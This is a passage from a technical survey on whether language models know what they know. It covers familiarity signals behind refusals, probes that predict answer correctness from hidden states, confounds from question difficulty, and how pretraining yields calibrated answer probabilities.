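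Anthropic's graphs would not show an effect like this because the method takes attention as given and explains only what the feed-forward networks do. Batson said in the lecture that he wouldn't be surprised if attention were crucial to choosing between strategies, in which case his team would be "totally blind" to the choice.

However, Ferrando and colleagues had to push the features hard, adding a vector about twice as large as the hidden state itself. A push of that size could trigger a refusal by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, checked this by using only values that the features take on real questions. They paired a question about a known entity with one about an unknown entity, copied the feature's value from the second into the first, and calculated how much of the difference in abstention came with it:

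share transferred = (abstention on known entities after copying − abstention on known entities before) / (abstention on unknown entities − abstention on known entities)

Suppose a model declines 10% of questions about known entities and 60% of questions about unknown ones. If copying the feature raises the rate for known entities from 10% to 15%, it has transferred 5 points of the 50-point difference, or a tenth.

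Che and Li found that only a small share transferred for both published features. The "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline much more often only when they pushed the feature beyond its natural range. Their test could detect effects at natural values, because it detected one for a separate refusal signal they used as a control.

They also tried a broader signal, the average difference between hidden states for known and unknown entities. In Llama, copying this signal into questions about known entities had a strong effect, but removing it from questions about unknown ones had a weak one. Gemma showed the opposite pattern. The models probably represent familiarity in several places, and the two published features are only a small part of what controls refusals. The same may be true of Haiku, since Anthropic's interventions had to be strong.

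### Knowing the name and knowing the fact

The way Ferrando and colleagues sorted their entities doesn't settle the case that misled Haiku. They dropped every entity about which a model got exactly one fact right. Someone like Karpathy, whose name and field a model knows but whose papers it doesn't, could be dropped or counted as known.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, trained probes to tell the names of 1,200 real Polish people and cities from 240 invented names. The probes are small classifiers that read a model's hidden states, in this case at the last token of the question. In the largest models of four families, they reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. A classifier that saw only the spelling of the names reached 0.79, so spelling may account for part of the result.

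The probes' scores were better at separating real names from invented ones than at predicting whether most of a model's answers about a real entity were right. In Bielik-11B, a Polish model, the AUROCs were 0.93 and 0.76 respectively. Qwen3-14B's hidden states separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.86, yet the model got most answers right for only 7 of 240 real entities and never declined to answer. Brzezinka writes that a model can register that an entity exists "while knowing no usable facts about it".

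*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), an earlier study of the Bielik family by the same author, similarly found that the familiarity signal showed when a model didn't know an entity, but not when it lacked a fact about one. The signal also worked well in the smallest models, while factual knowledge depended much more on size. That makes sense if a model needs to see a name only a few times to recognise it but many more examples to learn what the person did.

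*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, still claimed to recognise a specific person for 14% to 20% of invented names. These results come from the models' statements rather than their hidden states, so they don't show that the same kind of circuit is responsible. They do show that a sense of familiarity can be wrong about the name itself, before any particular fact is in question.

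### Too few layers, or the wrong training?

The Haiku circuit fits Batson's conjecture well. If the answer comes too late for a check, the network has to use a signal that is available earlier, such as familiarity. But training on refusals could produce the same circuit even in a network with plenty of layers to spare for a check.

If developers fine-tune a model to decline obscure questions, most of the examples will contain obscure names, so a rule that declines unfamiliar names will get most of them right. The network can already tell whether a name is familiar before this training. Ferrando and colleagues found their familiarity features with tools trained on Gemma before its chat training, and the same features affected refusals afterwards. Fine-tuning would therefore be unlikely to produce a slower check on the recalled fact, unless the examples also included many questions where the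 name is familiar but the model doesn't know the fact.

Brzezinka's results suggest that training plays a large role. All four of his largest models had a usable familiarity signal, but Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM (another Polish family) never declined in 1,600 answers each. Gemma 4 12B declined in 533 of 1,200 answers about real entities and 246 of 400 about invented ones. It declined in 52% to 64% of answers about real people but only 3% about cities. A limit on layers wouldn't obviously produce this gap. Brzezinka attributes it to a policy of caution about biographies, in addition to the familiarity signal.

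Brzezinka also found that Gemma 4's decision to answer or refuse can still be changed quite late in the forward pass. At layer 30, pushing the hidden states towards "familiar" cut refusals about unknown athletes from 73% to zero, and the model invented biographies for them. At layer 44, a different push, away from refusal, still cut refusals from 73% to 36%. So the network can still reverse the decision at least 14 layers after a point where familiarity can control it. In principle, the result of recall could influence the decision in those layers, but Brzezinka didn't test whether Gemma has the relevant fact by then.

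A later signal appears when researchers ask a model directly whether it can answer. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) corrupted the name in a question, then restored the original hidden states one layer at a time. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, restoring the states about two-thirds of the way up the network best recovered the original yes-or-no judgement. Earlier work on other models had located stored facts about a third of the way up.

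The Haiku circuit suggests the opposite order, with judgement before facts. But a model that only has to write "yes" or "no" doesn't need to prepare the fact itself for output, so it can use its upper layers for the judgement. The two results also measure different things, since a fact can be available at the name's token well before it reaches the end of the question, where the model starts its reply.

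Fu and colleagues also showed that training can improve a model's knowledge while worsening its self-assessment. They fine-tuned seven models on new facts, which made all seven more accurate but lowered the AUROC of the yes-or-no judgement in six. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, while its AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.52, hardly better than guessing. After further training on the judgement itself, its AUROC rose to 0.79 and its accuracy was 50%. The number of layers never changed, so training alone caused both the fall and the rise in AUROC.

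That doesn't refute the conjecture, because the model made its judgement in reply to a separate question, not while preparing an answer. A closer test would use only familiar names and compare facts the network retrieves in early layers with facts it retrieves in late ones. If a shortage of layers is the problem, the model should start answering without the right fact more often when retrieval would come late. If training is the problem, teaching the model to decline questions that pair a familiar name with a fact it doesn't know should fix the error however late retrieval would come, without losing the answers it already gets right.

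## Predicting success from the question alone

Before a model answers, its hidden states might reflect whether a name is familiar, how many steps a problem needs, or whether the network has already retrieved a fact. Researchers can look for all of these at once by measuring how well the hidden state at the end of the question predicts whether the answer will be right. It usually predicts this better than chance, but researchers dispute whether the prediction is based on what the model knows or only on how hard the question looks.

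### P(IK) and P(True)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured the confidence of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters before and after the models answered.

Their *P(True)* measures confidence after the model has answered. A second prompt repeats the question with the model's answer and asks whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false, and P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% for most answers. Adding examples improved its calibration more than its AUROC. On questions with short answers, showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models, perhaps because a model rates its own mistakes as plausible.

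*P(IK)*, short for the probability that "I know", is a confidence estimate that models were trained to give before answering. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and used the share of correct answers as the training target. They added a small output that estimates this share from the hidden state at the question's last token, then trained the whole network along with it. P(IK) therefore measures what a model can learn to predict, which may be more than its hidden states revealed before the training.

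The table gives the 52-billion-parameter model's results after training on trivia alone, and after training on every task listed except GSM8K.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (fill in a missing word) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
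| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (school maths in words) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia, the model ranked arithmetic problems very well by its chance of success, but the probabilities it gave were wrong, much like version C in the invented example earlier. On LAMBADA it gave low probabilities to nearly everything. Its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by predicting 50% every time. Training on more tasks helped a great deal, but the model was still overconfident on GSM8K, which it hadn't trained on.

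Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) only measures how hard a question is in general. They trained two models of the same design on different text and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the questions that only A got right and 0.41 on those that only B got right. Model B's average was 0.48 on its own questions and 0.41 on A's. So P(IK) does reflect something specific to each model, but the average difference was only about 0.06.

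Models A and B were also each trained to predict the other's successes. They predicted A's results equally well, both with an AUROC of 0.863. B was slightly better at predicting its own results, scoring 0.872 against A's 0.846. A different model could therefore learn most of what P(IK) captured.

### Probes at the last token of the prompt

Training a probe does not change the model. Researchers run the model on thousands of questions, record the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, let the model answer, and grade the answers. They then train the probe to predict the grades from the hidden states and test it on new questions.

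Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used about the simplest probe possible. They averaged the hidden states for questions that the model got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction:

w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here h is the hidden state for a new question and μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A positive score means h lies on the "right" side. The score isn't a probability, so the results measure discrimination but not calibration.

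The researchers tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained each probe on TriviaQA and applied it, unchanged, to other kinds of question. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the question's text alone, using embeddings from an OpenAI model, and asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
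|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, without access to the model it was predicting. On new material covering birth years, cities, medals and arithmetic, the probe was the best of the three methods in 22 of 24 cases. On GSM8K, no method did much better than guessing.

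Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the text classifier had learned patterns specific to trivia, while the probe had found a more general signal of the model's own competence. The second conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the probe might be detecting how well known a person or city is. That would help predict almost any model's success, and a summary of the question's meaning may not capture it. A probe on a different language model would be a fairer comparison.

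Programming is a harder test because the model has to write a whole solution after the probe has made its prediction. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested Qwen3-4B on 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The model's first attempt passed the tests on 40% of them. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which tasks the model would pass with an AUROC of 0.881, averaged over 50 random splits into training and test tasks. Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training tasks in each split, so the AUROC isn't inflated by picking the layer that did best on the test tasks.

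Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, and prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657. To remove the effect of length, Di Cicco predicted each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from prompt length and subtracted the prediction. A probe trained on what was left still reached an AUROC of 0.842.

### How hard the question looks

Length is only one sign of difficulty. LiveCodeBench also labels its tasks easy, medium or hard, and Di Cicco didn't check how well those labels alone predict success. Suppose that a third of the tasks fall in each group and that a model solves 80%, 30% and 5% of them respectively. These rates are invented, but they give an overall pass rate of 38%, close to the real one. A predictor that used only the label would then have an AUROC of 0.85, slightly above the probe's 0.842 after the correction for length. The probe may well detect more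 than the label, but these results don't establish that it does.

In every study of this kind, a probe could predict a model's success from how easy the question looks, without detecting anything about the model's knowledge. For example, it could distinguish a question about the capital of France from a harder one about a minor official in a small town. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme case. If a test mixes easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training ended, a probe can succeed by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The paper recommends comparing every probe with a classifier that uses only features of the prompt, such as the year, subject, length and certain keywords. Only the probe's improvement over that classifier counts as evidence of something inside the model.

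*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that the hidden states looked about three times as informative when a test did not control for question difficulty. On a logic task, the prompt alone predicted little beyond the question's difficulty, but the first tokens of the model's reasoning predicted more.

An estimate based only on how hard a question looks can still be useful. If questions that look hard produce more errors, the estimate can be calibrated and can help a system decide when to decline. But it can't distinguish between two equally hard-looking questions when the model can answer only one of them. It would also miss changes in the model's knowledge, for instance after fine-tuning on new facts.

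### Before and after the answer in HARISSA

In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared probes applied before and after the answer on the same questions. HARISSA, a system for small models that run on local hardware, uses probes to decide when a model should reason longer and when it should pass a question to a person.

The main tests used Qwen 3.5 4B on three sets of multiple-choice questions. MedQA and MedMCQA come from medical exams, and BBH covers general reasoning tasks. The model answered each question with its thinking mode off ("direct") and on ("think"). Besides the probes, the researchers trained a text-only classifier, which was given the question but not Qwen's hidden states. The table gives AUROCs from single runs for the original model and a version fine-tuned to make its hidden states predict correctness.

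| Task and mode | Text only | Before answer, original | After answer, original | Before answer, fine-tuned | After answer, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, direct | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| MedQA, think | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| MedMCQA, direct | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| MedMCQA, think | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| BBH, direct | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
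| BBH, think | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Alkiek and colleagues' main figures for the text-only classifier are 0.74 on BBH and 0.53 on MedQA, slightly below the averages of these single runs. The gap between the two benchmarks probably comes from how they are built. The researchers used sixteen multiple-choice tasks from BBH, some of which are the same puzzle in different sizes, such as tracking three, five or seven shuffled objects. A classifier can learn that seven objects are harder than three. MedQA's clinical cases look much alike, and whether the model gets one right depends more on whether it knows the relevant fact.

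So the pre-answer probe improves least on the text classifier in the tests where it scores highest. On BBH in direct mode, adding the original model's hidden state raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.74. On MedQA the gain was larger, from 0.54 to 0.59, but 0.59 is still a poor guide to which answers are right. Some of that gain may not reflect self-knowledge, since the text classifier was a small model and could have missed signs of difficulty that Qwen detected.

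With the fine-tuned model, the average AUROC over both modes rose from 0.63 before the answer to 0.83 after it on MedQA, and from 0.81 to 0.92 on BBH. This fits Batson's view that checking is easier once the answer is written. But part of the gain may come from knowing which answer the model gave, since sampling made that answer partly random.

The name "direct" is also misleading, because the prompt asked for written reasoning before the final letter in both modes. Direct replies to MedQA averaged 565 tokens. The first probe had to predict the outcome of that reasoning from a single forward pass, while the second could use everything the model had written. A cleaner test of Batson's conjecture would compare the two probes when the model replies with only one letter, always the most likely one.

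Fine-tuning usually improved the post-answer probe more than the pre-answer one, especially in direct mode. On MedQA in direct mode, it raised the post-answer probe's AUROC by 0.12, while the pre-answer probe gained no more than about 0.05 on any task in either mode. Perhaps the information needed for a better forecast isn't there before the model starts to write. Fine-tuning also had little effect on the 4B model's accuracy, which changed by between −1.5 and +1.7 points, depending on the task and mode. That is mild evidence against the worry that self-assessment uses up capacity, although the system relied on external probes and the model never had to act on the estimate.

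A weak forecast can still be useful if it saves enough work. On a single device, the pre-answer probe was so unreliable that the best setting never used it to skip the direct answer. On a server with four Qwen models, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, the probes let the system skip models that would probably fail. Accuracy on MedQA was 81.8% with skipping and 75.5% without it, and skipping took slightly less time.

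### Comparing a model with its peers

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran the fairer comparison needed after the earlier results. They used probes to predict the success of three models of similar size (Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B) from each model's own hidden states and from those of the others. If Llama's hidden states predict Qwen's success as well as Qwen's own do, the probe isn't using anything private to Qwen.

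Across all questions, a model's own states had no clear advantage over another model's states in predicting its success. But the models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a probe on Llama can predict Qwen's success largely by detecting whether Llama will succeed. To get round this, Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong.

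On these questions, a model's own states predicted factual success better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5%, but they had no advantage on maths. The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, as expected if it came from retrieving a fact. On maths, the model may do much of the work that decides success after the question ends, so its states at that point may hold little private information.

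The 5% probably overstates how much self-knowledge a model's own states provide. A probe on Llama has learned to treat signs of Llama's success as signs of Qwen's, and in this test those signs are always misleading, so the probe does worse than an uninformed guess. The test still supports the existence of private information, because the probe could only do that badly if Llama's states contained something specific to Llama.

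### Recalling the wrong fact

Even private information about a model's recall doesn't establish whether its answer is true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on something it has learned about the subject. Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". That association leads to a right answer when the model is asked where he studied, but a wrong one when it is asked where he was born.

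Researchers tested Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model on 12,293 unfinished sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". To classify the errors, they blocked attention from the end of the sentence to the name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They counted an error as *associated* with the name if the change was larger than the average for right answers. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

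A probe on the last token separated right answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but from associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. For Mistral, the AUROCs were 0.92 and 0.63. The probability the model gave its answer did not help separate right answers from associated errors, with AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.46.

The contrast arises partly because Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by how strongly the name influenced the output, so the associated errors were bound to resemble right answers more in that respect. Their better evidence comes from properties they didn't sort by. In Llama's early layers, for example, the hidden states over the name were about as large for associated errors as for right answers, and smaller for unassociated errors.

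Training the model to refuse produced the same split. After Llama learned to refuse 1,000 questions with unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused 28% of questions with associated errors, no more than the 29.5% it refused among questions it had been getting right. Training directly on associated errors raised refusals only to 33%.

Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's mistakes overall but 29% of its mistakes about the most popular subjects, where a user is least likely to expect one. Haiku's answer about Karpathy looks like an error of this kind, although nobody has run this test on it.

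Ashuach and colleagues respond that it is premature to conclude that models have no private knowledge of their own correctness, because agreement between models can hide such knowledge. But the two sets of results are compatible, because a model's states can show whether it has found something in memory, which another model's states can't fully show, without showing that what it found is wrong.

A similar confound affects probes on written answers. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, examined ordinary correctness probes in cases where a model endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a right one. The probes often scored the endorsed wrong answers higher than the rejected right ones. They tracked whether the model endorsed an answer, which usually matches whether the answer is right but didn't in these cases.

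### What a probe can read and what the model uses

A probe learns from thousands of marked answers, which the network itself never gets. It can therefore find a pattern that has no effect on what the model writes. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option that the model would choose. The first probe was right more often than the model, so some information pointing to the right option was present and the model didn't act on it. (Some of the gain may come from the probe's own training, which could teach it regularities in the test.)

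In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' experiments, probe scores were especially low for questions to which models replied "I don't know", lower than for questions they tried and got wrong. The models may have used the signal to decide whether to answer, or both the signal and the decision may have depended on something else, such as an obscure name. To tell which, researchers would have to change the signal and count the refusals, as Ferrando and colleagues did with familiarity features. Such results need caution, because Che and Li's follow-up found that those features had little effect at their natural strength. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, similarly found that a probe could predict failure partway through written reasoning, but the model didn't necessarily use that signal to judge its own work.

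The models' stated confidence usually predicted success less accurately than the probe did, so the models didn't express much of the information the probe found. The one exception was Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic, where its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the probe. A probe trained on trivia can miss information that the model has.

In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' models, the probe's AUROC levelled off around the middle of the network. That leaves about half the layers for turning a forecast into a refusal, so a shortage of layers doesn't explain why models leave this signal unused. If the upper layers routinely ran a same-pass check on the answer as it formed, the AUROC should have kept rising there, because checking the answer should predict success better than the question alone. However, a simple probe could miss a check that happens on only a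 few questions, or one that the network represents differently from one subject to the next.

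## Answer probabilities: confidence that comes with the answer

A model may not need a separate check, because its next-token probabilities already express a degree of confidence. If a model gives "Canberra" 60% and "Sydney" 40% as the capital of Australia, we can read the 60% as its confidence in Canberra. If such probabilities match how often the answers are right, the model is calibrated without using any layers to judge its answers, and Batson's trade-off matters much less.

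Base models have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as chatbots. The probability they give an answer often matches how often answers with that probability are correct. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) cites strong evidence of this match, called calibration, on questions where one token is the whole answer, such as A, B, C or D in a multiple-choice test. Developers don't train base models to be calibrated, so ordinary training must somehow produce calibration.

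### Why a lower loss means better calibration

In pretraining, a model predicts each token in a large collection of text. Training lowers its *cross-entropy loss*, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%.

Cross-entropy is a *proper* loss, meaning that forecasting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. If an event happens half the time, for example, the best forecast is 50%. The squared error in the Brier score is also proper. A model with the lowest possible loss would therefore be calibrated, but real networks don't reach that minimum.

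Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, showed that a much weaker condition is enough. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no *post-processing* rule can lower its expected loss. Such a rule replaces the model's probability with another, based only on that probability.

Suppose a model is right half the time when it assigns an answer a probability of 60%. Its average squared error on those questions is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. If it assigned 50% instead, the error would be 0.25. Replacing 60% with 50% is a very simple rule, and we would expect the model to learn it during long training.

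Błasiok and colleagues also proved a version for models that are only roughly calibrated. It covers rules whose correction changes gradually with the probability:

(calibration error)² ≤ possible reduction in squared loss ≤ 2 × calibration error

This calibration error is a smoothed variant of ECE. In the example, it is 0.1, and the squared loss can be reduced by 0.01, the square of that error. If no gradual rule could lower a model's squared loss by more than 0.0001, the model's calibration error would be at most 0.01.

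The adjustment needs very little depth because it turns one number into another without using the question, the answer or any stored fact. Błasiok and colleagues note that a network of constant depth can carry out such rules, and they describe this as "adding a few layers". So in the inequality a + c + r ≤ L, c is a few layers for this adjustment, however hard the question is. The adjustment may need no extra layers, since the researchers conjecture that training can build it into the existing weights of a deep enough network.

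A model with too little depth can still be badly calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues give the example of logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the data. Half of the data points belong to one group, spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half to another, spread evenly between −1 and 3. The correct probability that a point belongs to the second group is 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. An S-shaped curve can't follow those steps, so logistic regression is badly calibrated here even when its loss is as low as it can get.

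The loss also has to be low on examples outside the training data. Earlier image classifiers nearly memorized their small training sets and were overconfident. Language models train on so much text that their loss on new text is nearly the same as their loss on the training data.

### From tokens to meanings

All of this concerns a single prediction, but most answers require several. A model might say that the capital of France is Paris with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so its first-token probabilities may reflect its choice of phrasing more than its choice of city.

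Nakkiran and his colleagues therefore group replies by meaning. They ask the model the same question many times, reduce each reply to its core answer, and count how often each answer appears. The share of the most common answer is the model's *semantic confidence*. The model is *semantically calibrated* if this confidence matches its accuracy. For example, among questions where the share is 70%, the most common answer should be right 70% of the time.

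Here is an invented example with six possible replies to the question about Australia. The last column shows an adjustment explained below.

| Opening | Replies that say Canberra | Replies that say Sydney | Probability of the opening | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 30% | – | 30% | 25% |
| "Sydney" | – | 10% | 10% | 12.5% |
| "It's" | 15% | 25% | 40% | 43.75% |
| "The capital is" | 15% | 5% | 20% | 18.75% |
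| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% | 100% |

The semantic confidence is 60% for Canberra, although no single reply has a probability above 30%. The most likely first token is "It's", which doesn't name a city. A program that always picks the most likely token would then write "It's Sydney", even though the model gives Canberra a higher total probability.

Suppose that this model's top answer is right only half the time when its share is 60%. To lower the loss, training should cut that share to 50%. It can do this by multiplying the probability of every Canberra reply by 2/3 and then scaling up the probabilities of all six replies so that they add to 100%. But the model produces one token at a time, so part of the change has to happen at the first token. "The capital is" usually leads to Canberra, so it should become slightly less likely, and "It's" slightly more likely.

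The size of each change follows from a formula that Nakkiran and colleagues derive:

new probability of a token ∝ old probability × (1 + (m − 1) × g)

Here m is the factor for the top answer (2/3 in the example), and g is the chance that the reply ends in the top answer after the model writes that token. For "It's", g is 15/40, or 0.375. The formula gives 40% × (1 − 0.375/3) = 35%, and dividing by 0.8 raises this to 43.75%.

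So before the model writes anything, the network has to represent which answer each opening is likely to lead to. If it does, a circuit of constant depth can make the adjustment. The adjustment doesn't depend on which city is right. In the example, it takes 10 points away from the correct answer, because the same rule applies to every question where the top answer has 60%.

### Predicting one's own answer

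The result is a theory of when calibration over meanings should appear without anyone training for it. It has three steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

1. A model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of the kind above can lower its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this.
2. Pretraining finds any such adjustment that is easy to learn. This is an assumption, although an earlier theorem supports a weaker version of it.
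3. The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can readily predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone. The researchers prove that a shallow circuit could then carry it out, which doesn't guarantee that training will find that circuit.

The third step also depends on timing. A base model should be calibrated over meanings if it "knows", before its first token, how often it would end up saying Canberra. This is easier than a same-pass check, which has to assess whether Canberra is right, but the likely answers must still be available early enough to influence the first token.

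One-word answers meet the condition almost automatically, because the first-token probabilities are the probabilities of the possible answers. Written reasoning often doesn't meet it, as on a hard maths problem, where the model can't predict its final answer from the question because it needs the reasoning to reach that answer.

The theory also covers only training with a proper loss. Developers usually turn a base model into a chatbot in stages. The first, *supervised fine-tuning*, trains it to imitate example replies and still uses cross-entropy. Later stages reward replies that people or automatic graders prefer, and the theory does not imply that a model stays calibrated after them.

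### Tests on base models, chat models and written reasoning

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems (GSM8K, at school level, and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA, which was selected to be hard for older OpenAI models). Each experiment collected 50 replies to each of up to 10,000 questions. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, on maths only, after written reasoning.

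| Model and kind of reply | Does the theory predict calibration? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base, short phrase or sentence | Yes | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base, written reasoning | No | Underconfident |
| Chat, short phrase or sentence | No | Many miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Chat, written reasoning | No | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Among base models that answered at once, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. This seriously weakens the idea that self-assessment has to take capacity away from answering. The strongest evidence comes from maths problems, many of which need more steps than a model can fit into one pass. The base models didn't become overconfident even when they had to answer these problems immediately. Apparently, a network that runs out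 of layers can spread its probability over several candidate answers, and this spread indicates its uncertainty.

Training, rather than a lack of layers, causes chat models to lose this calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, all with the same number of layers: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one that had also gone through *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The first two were fairly well calibrated, but the third was significantly worse.

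Base models that reason in writing were underconfident on GSM8K because their most common answer was nearly always right, but its share of the replies was well below 100%. Suppose that 35 of 50 replies reach the right number and the other 15 give various wrong ones. The semantic confidence is 70%, which is too low for the most common answer but equals the chance that any single reply to this question is right. The 70% is therefore a good pre-answer confidence but a poor post-answer one. To give a better post-answer confidence, the model would have to recognise the most common answer when it reached it.

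The researchers also tested the condition about self-prediction directly. They added a small set of weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained these weights to produce, straight from a GSM8K question, the answers that the model would otherwise have reached in its own style of reply. The original model was well calibrated where this training worked well and poorly calibrated where it worked badly, which happened with written reasoning and when the smallest model replied in sentences.

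This supports the theory, but there were only 15 combinations of model and style, all on one dataset. Most of the bad cases come from written reasoning, so something else about reasoning could explain the correlation. The smallest model's full-sentence answers are better evidence, because the condition failed there without any written reasoning.

Two limits matter for anyone who wants to use this kind of confidence. It should hold only for questions that resemble the training text in the right way. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, where the text itself often favours the wrong answer. And although the confidence costs the network little, measuring it takes many replies to the same question, unless the answer is a single token. (Asking the model to state a percentage is cheaper, but that number can differ from the probabilities.)

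### What the last layers do

The theory explains why training should adjust a model's probabilities, but not where in the network the adjustment happens. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traces part of this adjustment to the final layer of several older models, including GPT-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 2 7B.

Some neurons there have large output weights, which suggests that they matter, but they have almost no direct effect on the score of any token. They write to a few directions in the hidden state that contribute almost nothing in the network's output step. In GPT-2 Small, only about a dozen of the hidden state's 768 dimensions are like this.

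These *entropy neurons* work through normalization. Before the output step, the network divides the hidden state by a measure of its overall size. An active entropy neuron makes the hidden state larger in a direction that doesn't affect the token scores, so the division shrinks the parts that do. The scores move closer together, which makes the model less confident without changing the order of the tokens. For example, two tokens with scores of 3 and 1 get probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the division halves the scores to 1.5 and 0.5, the probabilities become 73% and 27%.

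A second group, *token frequency neurons*, moves the probabilities towards or away from each token's overall frequency, which is a sensible fallback when the context gives little guidance.

Stolfo and colleagues studied one entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small. The neuron slightly raised the loss on tokens that the model predicted correctly, but it prevented very large losses when the model was confident and wrong. In one text, the model wrongly assigned a high probability to "Mes" continuing as "Mesotherapy", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss.

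The same neuron was especially active on repeated text. The researchers showed GPT-2 each 100-token passage twice in a row. On the second reading, the model can copy what follows from the first, so it becomes very confident. When the researchers held the neuron at its usual level from the first reading, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, fell by up to 70%, which showed that the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. The neuron's signal came from attention components about halfway up the network that detect repetition. Disabling three of them brought the neuron's activity close to its level on the first reading.

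In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) tracked calibration across the layers of several open models. They conclude that it is "a distributed phenomenon" that develops throughout the forward pass, not only in the final projection onto the vocabulary. That fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that the second half of a network makes many small adjustments to its predictions.

### A check, or only a change of scale?

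If a network divided its scores by the same number on every question, it would only rescale its confidence. With two possible answers, that could correct calibration but would leave AUROC unchanged.

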